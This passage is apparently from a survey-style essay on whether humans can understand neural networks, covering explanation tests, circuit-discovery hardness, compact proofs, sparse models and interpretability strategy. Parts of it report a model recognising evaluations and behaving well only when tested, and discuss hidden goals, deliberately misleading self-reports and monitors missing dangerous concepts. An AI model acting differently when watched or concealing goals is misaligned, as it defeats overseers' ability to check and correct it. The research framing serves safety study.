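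That would be a serious problem for plans to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. It would be a much smaller problem for explanatory optimism, because people can understand tacit knowledge by understanding the mechanism that produces it. As far as anyone knows, no part of the modular addition network represents the rule that numbers start again at 0 after 112, but anyone who understands its circles can see why it follows that rule.

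### What an explanation should pass

The failures in this section suggest six checks for any claim to have explained part of a network:

1. Before looking at the results, the researchers say which behaviour and inputs they mean to explain, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure success.
2. The explanation fits the trained network better than the same method's explanations fit suitable random networks. If the claim is about what later layers compute, the random networks should keep the trained embeddings.
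3. It predicts what specific interventions will change and what they will leave alone. An effect on behaviour isn't enough. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden disruption had affected other regions too, so it didn't reveal what the silenced region does.
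4. The explanation's length includes any translation between the network and the explanation, and the translation works on inputs that played no part in fitting it.
5. The main findings survive a change of random seed, dataset or method. If only a subspace or a general algorithm survives, the researchers claim only that.
6. The researchers look for rivals and report all those that fit equally well, along with whatever they could not explain.

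Few explanations have passed all six checks, and some checks are much easier to run than others. A comparison with random networks doesn't require retraining the language model, whereas a thorough search for rival explanations is impossible in any large network. The explanation of modular addition does well on interventions and on repetition in other networks, but less well on the check for rivals, because researchers later found one, the Pizza algorithm.

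## What would count as evidence for or against the premise?

An explanation that passes demanding checks shows that people can understand at least part of one network. The work on modular addition produced such an explanation, and later failures on other networks would not change that. A failed attempt shows much less, because an explanation may exist that the researchers lacked the tools or time to find. But success with one small network is weak evidence about others, and explanatory optimism is a claim about most or all of what matters in a whole class of networks.

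### How much a failed search shows

Let p be the probability that an intelligible explanation of some behaviour exists, and s the probability that a search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that it exists falls to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

For example, suppose p is 70%. If a search had a 5% chance of finding an explanation if one exists, its failure lowers p to 69%. If it had a 90% chance, its failure lowers p to 19%. Ten failures at 5% each would lower p to 58% if the searches were independent, but researchers mostly share the same methods, so ten failures usually count for less.

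The formula assumes that a search never succeeds by mistake. Suppose a method produces an apparent explanation 50% of the time when a real one exists and 40% of the time when none does. A success then raises the probability that an explanation exists only from 70% to 74%, which is why comparisons with random networks matter.

Researchers can estimate s by hiding a known structure and searching for it. When Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations, most of the autoencoders missed nearly all the true directions. If such an autoencoder fails to find a feature in a real network, that is almost no evidence that the feature is absent. The estimate is rough, though, because planted structure may be easier or harder to find than structure that training produces.

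### Why circuits can be hard to find

There are mathematical reasons to expect s to be low for some kinds of search. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find circuits in networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. In the paper, a sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed.

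The basic problem Adolfi and colleagues study is to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input, or to report that there is none. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because one only has to run it. But a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Under standard assumptions, the problem stays hard even for networks with few layers, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

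The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit requires a search. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test examples often fail on other inputs. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so no general method can efficiently determine how many alternatives an explanation has.

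Some less ambitious problems are easy, such as finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without. Suppose we remove a network's neurons in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and, except by luck, wrong once all the neurons are gone, so some removal must make it wrong. We can find such a removal in a network of a million neurons with about 20 runs, by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient and needs the neuron removed next, though it may contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding circuits like this but unlikely to find minimal ones.

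These results are about how hard circuits are to find, not whether they exist. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so a smallest one must exist. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) makes the same point about its own version of the problem. The theorems don't establish whether the smallest circuit is small, or whether anyone could understand it. They also concern the worst case, and circuits in trained networks might be easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

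The results also make explanatory optimism harder to refute. Determining that no small circuit exists is part of the same problem, so researchers have no generally efficient way to do that either.

### Compact proofs

If someone understands how a network works, they should be able to prove, without testing every input, that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure of understanding. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copies what it attends to.

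The researchers devised 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for these networks. Each combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

| Basis of the proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 16.8 million inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
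| Splitting the network into three paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is shorter because, in this design, a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The shortest proofs also rely on how attention increases with the size of a number. One technique uses the fact that some parts of the network vary little. Without it, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

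Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. So a compact proof tests whether an explanation is both short and faithful. A good guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence, because a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

A poor guarantee is much harder to interpret, because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 100 small errors, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer usually wins by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee it.

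Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced several of the attention head's matrices with simpler approximations. Each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee became trivial. They could have multiplied out the matrices to show that the errors didn't accumulate, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. Even so, people can easily understand that the network attends to the largest number and copies it.

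ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations as an alternative for the same network. With a heuristic explanation, we don't have to assume the worst about unexplained errors, so in the example above we could estimate their total as 0.1, but the conclusion is no longer guaranteed.

Compact proofs don't yet work for whole language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. In its main experiments, on a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers of neurons but not for the whole model. This failure is only weak evidence against an intelligible explanation, because unstructured error can also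 cause it.

### Counting the bits

Description length can measure an explanation without requiring a proof. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost of an explanation into three parts:

L = L(wiring) + L(components) + L(interpretation).

The first two are the bits needed to write down how the network's components connect and what each one does. The last is what it takes to relate the components to concepts the reader has. The explanation also has to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each component to within a chosen error, so calling a component "a mathematical function" isn't enough.

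Splitting a network into more components shortens the description of each one but lengthens the description of how they connect. It can also make the components harder to interpret. Suppose one description of a network takes 5,000 bits to write down and 1,000 to interpret, and another takes 3,000 to write down and 4,000 to interpret. The second description is shorter, but the whole explanation, including the interpretation, is 1,000 bits longer.

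Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code in which components that are easier to interpret have shorter descriptions. They say that a network's failure to compress under this code would indicate that its components have no simpler interpretation. But researchers would have to know in advance what people find easy to interpret, and failing to find a compression doesn't prove that none exists. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

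Counting bits is more useful for ranking rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a set of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them, which they take from Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small change to an explanation E should increase

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of E. Suppose researchers add an exception to an explanation so that it fits some awkward results. If the exception takes 50 bits to state and improves the fit by 30, it is probably a patch and they should leave it out. If it improves the fit by 80 bits, they should keep it. This helps in choosing between two explanations, but it can't show that people understand the better one.

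### Replacing part of a network with code

Another test is to write a program from an explanation, put it in place of the part of the network that it describes, and see how well the network still works. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced neurons with polynomials and found no change in accuracy. For language models, researchers often report the share of the loss recovered:

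1 − (loss with replacement − normal loss) / (loss with the part removed − normal loss).

If a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 without the part and is 2.4 with the replacement, the score is 0.9. But the score depends heavily on how much removing the part raises the loss. If the loss rises only to 2.5, the same replacement scores 0.2. A replacement can also score 0.9 and still fail seriously on rare inputs.

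*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports this score for a crosscoder's reconstructions of the story-writing model. The average was above 0.9 in the first layer but 0.13 in the last. At face value, the crosscoder missed most of what mattered in the last layer. But it had only 1,536 features, and a larger one might have done better.

How well a replacement matches the original also depends on the inputs used to test it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) notes that researchers usually check replacements on ordinary text, and instead calculates limits on how far a replacement's output could differ from the original's over a whole range of inputs around a sentence. In GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers. Retraining one replacement with this test in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90%, so much of the original discrepancy came from how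 the replacement was trained. The test may also be too strict, because the range can include activations that no real sentence would produce.

A successful replacement is evidence for human understanding only if a person could follow how it works, because another opaque network could replace a layer and get a perfect score. The test is most informative when people write the replacement code from the explanation alone, without copying the original weights, and when the code is short enough to read.

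### Predicting what the network will do

The most direct test of understanding is whether people can use an explanation to predict something new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the relevant virtue fruitfulness and define it as the probability that an explanation assigns to data that weren't available when someone devised it. They distinguish it from accuracy, which is how well the explanation fits the data that person already had.

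To test explanatory optimism, researchers could give one group of people an explanation and another group only examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Both groups would then predict the network's answers to new inputs and the effects of new interventions. If the second group gave the correct outcome a probability of 50% on average, and the first gave it 80%, the explanation would add roughly 0.7 bits of information per prediction. A third group could receive a convincing explanation of a different network, to check that the first group didn't improve just because reading an explanation made them more confident or more careful.

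The choice of questions matters, because anyone who can add could predict nearly all of the modular addition network's answers without knowing about its circles. The questions should therefore be about mistakes, unusual inputs or the effects of changing activations. Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating the correct name would mislead GPT-2 is a good example, although it was made by researchers, not by readers who had only the explanation.

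Readers might fail such a test because the explanation was badly taught or they needed more practice. They might also pass without understanding anything, by following the instructions step by step as a computer would. A time limit would make that harder but might also exclude people who understand slowly. Schut and colleagues' chess lessons came close to this kind of test, but the grandmasters learned from examples rather than from an explanation in words.

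Testing a label by having a language model predict where a feature will be active shows only whether the model can use the label. People and models may not find the same explanations useful, so this test can't replace one with human readers.

### Does the explained share change with size?

If networks use more concepts that people can't understand as they grow, researchers should be able to explain a smaller share of their behaviour. Olah's curve predicts this decline beyond roughly human level. Researchers could test this by applying one method to models that differ only in size, keeping the same standard of success and increasing their effort in step with model size.

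The result would still be hard to interpret, because a larger model may do everything a smaller one does and more. Suppose researchers measure how much each model improves on guessing, and can explain 3 of the 6 units of improvement in a small model and 3.6 of 8 in a large one. The share they can explain has fallen from 50% to 45%, although the amount has risen. Comparing the models on a fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but would leave out the larger model's new abilities, where alien concepts are most likely.

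The crosscoder study gives some indirect evidence about whether larger models are harder to explain. It found that, for each neuron and input, one feature supplied about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. Raising it further reduced accuracy, and this trade-off looked very similar across language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. This suggests that larger models are not harder to separate into features in this way. It isn't evidence about whether people can understand the features, or about what share of the models' behaviour they explain.

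### What a refutation would look like

An experimental refutation would start with a representation that matters to a network's behaviour but that nobody can interpret. Pierucci and colleagues describe how researchers could establish the first part. They would find a candidate in one set of data and test it in another, using a fixed procedure. Interventions on it would have to produce specific effects that random directions of the same size did not. The researchers could then calculate a Bayes factor,

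P(data | specific effect) / P(data | general disruption).

A value of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times as probable if the representation had an effect of its own as if any similar disturbance had the same effect.

Even a very large Bayes factor would show only that the representation was important, not that it was alien. To show that it was alien, researchers would need to know how often their interpretation methods fail on representations that people can understand. Suppose that 99% of important representations are intelligible, and that a method fails on 5% of the intelligible ones and all of the rest. If it fails on a particular representation, there is still an 83% chance that people could understand it. If a second, independent method with the same failure rates also fails, the chance falls to 20%, and if a third such method fails, it falls to about 1%.

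A strong case is possible with these invented numbers, but the real failure rates are hard to measure. Researchers can test their methods only on representations they already understand, which are probably easier to understand than the rest. The methods also share assumptions, so they may all fail for the same reason, as they might on something like Smith's loop counter. To make a convincing case, people would therefore need to study the whole mechanism around the representation, and good teachers would need to spend a long time trying to explain it. Even then, one alien representation would refute only the strong principle. To refute the weak principle, such representations would have to be responsible for a large share of what matters.

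A mathematical refutation would prove that no short approximate explanation exists for most networks of some natural kind. The quadrilemma doesn't do this, because it applies only to completely faithful explanations. A proof could instead work by counting:

1. Suppose a class contains N networks, and any two of them differ by more than 2ε on some measure of behaviour.
2. An explanation that describes one of these networks to within ε can't also describe another to within ε.
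3. There are fewer than 2^ℓ possible explanations shorter than ℓ bits.
4. So if N is a thousand times 2^ℓ, fewer than one network in a thousand has an approximate explanation that short.

Networks that memorise random tables already fit this argument. To get 90% of 10,000 random digits right, an explanation would typically need about 25,000 bits. But such networks don't generalise, and a short explanation leaves out only a list of facts. Refuting the premise would require finding similar variety among networks that generalise well, and showing that the variety is in how they work. It would also require showing that people couldn't understand the long explanations one part at a time.

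It would be even harder to prove such a thing about a single network. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any sound system of mathematical proof, there is a limit such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above it. So although mathematicians can prove that most long strings have no short description, they can't in general prove it of a given string. They might avoid this limit by counting only explanations that a person could use in a reasonable time, but then they would need a mathematical model of the person.

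### Definitions that a proof would need

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for this kind of work before anyone tries to prove or refute the principle. They want definitions of explanatory complexity classes and explanatory universality, a way to show that two intelligences belong to the same class, and a way to measure "most" of a network's behaviour.

Researchers could test a narrower version of the premise without a full theory. For example, they could test whether at least 90% of language models of a certain kind have an explanation of under 100 pages from which an engineer could learn, within a month, to predict 90% of the effects of a fixed list of interventions. They would have to choose the list before they saw any explanations, and include rare but dangerous behaviour if they cared about it. All these figures are arbitrary, and changing them could change the answer, since the claim might be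 false with a limit of 100 pages but true with a limit of 1,000.

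## Does interpretability research need the premise to be true?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. If people can't understand most of what matters in a network, researchers will meet obstacles that better methods can't remove. Researchers should therefore consider changing direction if someone makes a convincing argument against the weak principle. Nobody has made such an argument or proved the principle, so researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing whether it holds.

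If success means explaining most of a network to people, interpretability research almost by definition needs the premise to be true. But suppose people could only ever understand 30% of what matters in a network, and that this included how it decides whether to deceive its users. Explaining that 30% would still be very valuable, even though the weak principle would be false.

The claim is most convincing when the aim is to learn from a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect machines to reach some frontiers of knowledge before people do, and worry that people will then live in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. People might use interpretability to learn what the machines have learned. This requires human understanding, because understanding is the aim, though people could still learn part of what a network has learned. Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial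 interest in optimism, reports a small success in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a network trained on genomes. Biologists already had the tree, so nobody learned new biology from this, but it shows that scientific knowledge can be recovered from a network.

### Scanning for faults

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a more limited aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He mainly argues that behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compares talking to a model to test it for deception with asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

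In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He feared this might be too late, because AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Neither of his deadlines for interpretability has passed, and researchers have since had at least one success of the kind he hoped for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes it. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

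A reliable scan for most faults still looks distant. Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. A scan would also have to cover a great deal. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

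A scan doesn't require the weak principle. A doctor can recognise a tumour on an MRI image without knowing how the brain thinks, provided that tumours look different from healthy tissue. Similarly, engineers could detect deception in a network they mostly didn't understand, if deception left a recognisable sign. But Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block every way of tricking the models into giving dangerous information, and a scan that finds most faults can't guarantee that.

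### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should plan as if the mechanistic approach will fail. Large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole behaves in ways that the parts do not. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and that people shouldn't expect to explain an AI's decisions in more detail than their own.

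Their comparison with weather supports the claim that people can understand a network without understanding it weight by weight. Meteorologists understand storms through compact, higher-level descriptions, such as fronts and pressure. Explanatory optimism needs networks to have similar regularities. Their comparison with a driver is weaker, because drivers can't inspect their own neurons, whereas researchers can inspect and change every activation in a network.

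Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that nobody could reduce a terabyte of weights to a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the network could probably have been far smaller. This is another version of the argument from length, and few optimists are asking for an explanation that short. Their stronger point is that a short explanation leaves out exceptions, the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

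The rest of their case is based on the field's past results. They cite maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset, but responded to quite different kinds in another. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that carried out one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

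Goodfire replies that the field is young, and guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on it full time. It also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain. The field's record of failed searches is only weak evidence that explanations don't exist. It is better evidence about where to spend money, because engineers can't use an explanation that nobody can find, even if it exists.

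Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather fund representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. For that to work, some pattern must correspond to honesty and people must be able to recognise what changing it does, though they don't need to know how the network produces it. So even the critics' alternative relies on limited versions of the claims about structure and grasp.

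### Judging methods by their results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up that goal to work on whatever would most help advanced AI go well. Its members were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made. Sparse autoencoders still left large, persistent errors. When researchers removed part of a network, the rest often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret.

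*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress with "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt on today's models and which resemble problems they expect in future ones. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it was unclear how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from concrete tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not.

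The team's main example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood little of what was happening in the model. They needed only one local piece of structure, a concept people already had, and a way to find it. All of that could be available in an otherwise incomprehensible network.

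Understanding matters more when researchers check what they have done. The team says a core difficulty is making sure a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of tests and not from a side effect. For instance, subtracting a direction might have made the model more careless. Knowing what else the model uses that direction for would help researchers tell which explanation is right.

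Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if researchers combine interpretability with other safeguards. If the misses were spread evenly, a monitor would detect a dangerous concept 81% of the times the model used it. But if the monitor always missed the same 10% of concepts, it would never detect a dangerous one among them. Alien concepts are likely to be in that 10%, so a monitor that is good enough on average may still depend on the model having no dangerous alien concepts.

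Some researchers object to the pragmatic approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods using a model's internals have to compete with simpler methods that don't, so work survives by outperforming the alternatives rather than by producing understanding.

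The danger is real but depends on the choice of task. The DeepMind team allows open-ended exploration if researchers later check their findings against a task. Some of the team's tasks also test understanding directly. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it. Someone who chose only tasks like these would be testing part of explanatory optimism.

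### Betting on full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He argues first that understanding a model makes it easier to tell apart hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether or not the model is scheming. He compares this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. His second argument is that future systems will differ from current ones. Someone who has fixed a program by changing settings at random can't tell when the fix will stop working, and knowing why it works gives them a better chance of noticing.

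Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal without defining full understanding. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures, so he recommends starting with weaker measures and making them stricter as methods improve.

He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, so his position only needs the premise to be likely enough to be worth betting on. A project with a 5% chance of success is reasonable if success would be worth more than 20 times what the alternative would reliably achieve. His position can therefore survive doubt about the premise, though not a refutation of it.

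A commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail that an AI takes in from the world. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question wouldn't be enough for a perfect answer either, because the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong. The commenter also argued that a good but imperfect answer is no longer a distinctively ambitious goal. This is a strong objection to seeking complete certainty, but it is weaker against Gao's comparison with a debugger, since programmers find faults without first ruling out every other one.

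Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether each small region of a network's inputs might have its own explanation even if no single explanation covers every region. A person could then understand any one answer by looking up the explanation for that input's region. To guarantee how the network behaves everywhere, they would also need to know that the regions cover every possible input.

### Building networks that people can understand

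Explanatory optimism concerns the networks that training happens to produce. Developers could instead try to train networks that are easier to explain. They would then need only one capable network to have an explanation that humans can understand, not all or most of them.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a fixed standard with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally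 well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

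A second circuit decides whether to close one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model closes two. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The whole model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

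Gao and colleagues needed about a day of work to understand each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

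Three studies from 2026 had mixed results. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had shown that deleting a circuit badly damages performance on its task, so the circuit's parts matter, but they might work differently when the rest of the network is running normally.

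Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights people could describe without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured the share of the loss recovered. A good rule had to apply to at most half of the text and recover at least 75% of the loss, while its opposite could recover at most 25%.

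Short rules for when a weight matters reliably passed tests on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still have no such rule. The rules also don't explain what a weight contributes when it matters.

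The cost may be lower with a different kind of sparsity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and limited how many neurons could be active at once. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer were active for each token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether the neuron would be active 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Across their models, the loss roughly followed

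L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M sets the width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 costs no accuracy if the layers become about 2.3 times wider. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that can do much more than write simple stories.

An understandable network doesn't automatically explain an opaque one that does the same job, because the two may work differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model together with translations between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. The result is promising, but the task was very simple.

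If developers used only networks they could explain, the weaker premise would be enough for safety, even if other networks were unintelligible. But the understandable networks would have to be good and cheap enough for people to choose them. They would also need to store as many facts as any other network with the same knowledge, so a complete explanation could still be too long for one person to understand.

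### Leaving the explanation with an AI system

Another way to weaken the premise is to require only that an AI system can hold the explanation and answer people's questions about it. The system might be a separate model that has studied the network, or the network itself. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy.

As with unfamiliar concepts, this counts as human understanding if the system teaches people something, but not if it only gives them a verdict. An engineer who learns why a network made a mistake, and can then predict similar mistakes, understands that part of the network. A harder case is someone who can get a clear answer to any question but could never hold all the answers in mind at once. Like the reader of an encyclopaedia, they have real understanding, but only of what they have looked up.

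Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between believing a model because it has usually been right and believing it because of the content of its explanation. The same distinction applies to an AI that explains another AI. If people can understand and test its explanations, they can rely on the content. Otherwise they rely on its track record, as they already do with the network they wanted to understand.

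Barez and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its own behavior may be plausible but made up, overconfident, or deliberately misleading, or may change when the question is rephrased. They recommend testing such explanations by experiment. For example, if an explanation cites a fact as a cause of the model's decision, researchers can replace the model's representation of that fact and see whether the decision changes.

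Such checks work well for particular answers but badly for claims that something is absent. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions about a network and lies only in answer to the one that would reveal a dangerous goal. Someone who checks 100 answers at random has a 90% chance of missing the lie. They also have to trust that they asked the right questions. Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's own reports can't establish that it has no hidden objectives.

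A proof would require much less trust. If an AI system produced a proof that a network never does a certain thing, a simple program could check it, and people would need to trust only the checker and the description of the network. They wouldn't have to follow the proof, but they would still have to understand what it proved, which is easy for "never outputs this word" and very hard for "never deceives anyone".

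The following table shows how much of each of the three claims four different aims require.

| Aim | Structure | Grasp | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Some part of the network that controls the behaviour | People must recognise the effect, but needn't know how it comes about | Researchers must find that part |
| Detecting faults | A sign that reliably accompanies the fault | People must know what the sign indicates, but not the whole mechanism | Researchers must find the sign, including for faults they didn't expect |
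| Guaranteeing behaviour | A manageable account of everything that could affect the guarantee | People must understand what is guaranteed; they must also understand the reasons, unless a machine checks a proof | Researchers or an AI system must find the whole account |
| Learning science from the model | A compact account of something the network knows about the world | Essential, because human understanding is the aim | Researchers must find the knowledge they want to learn, but not everything else |
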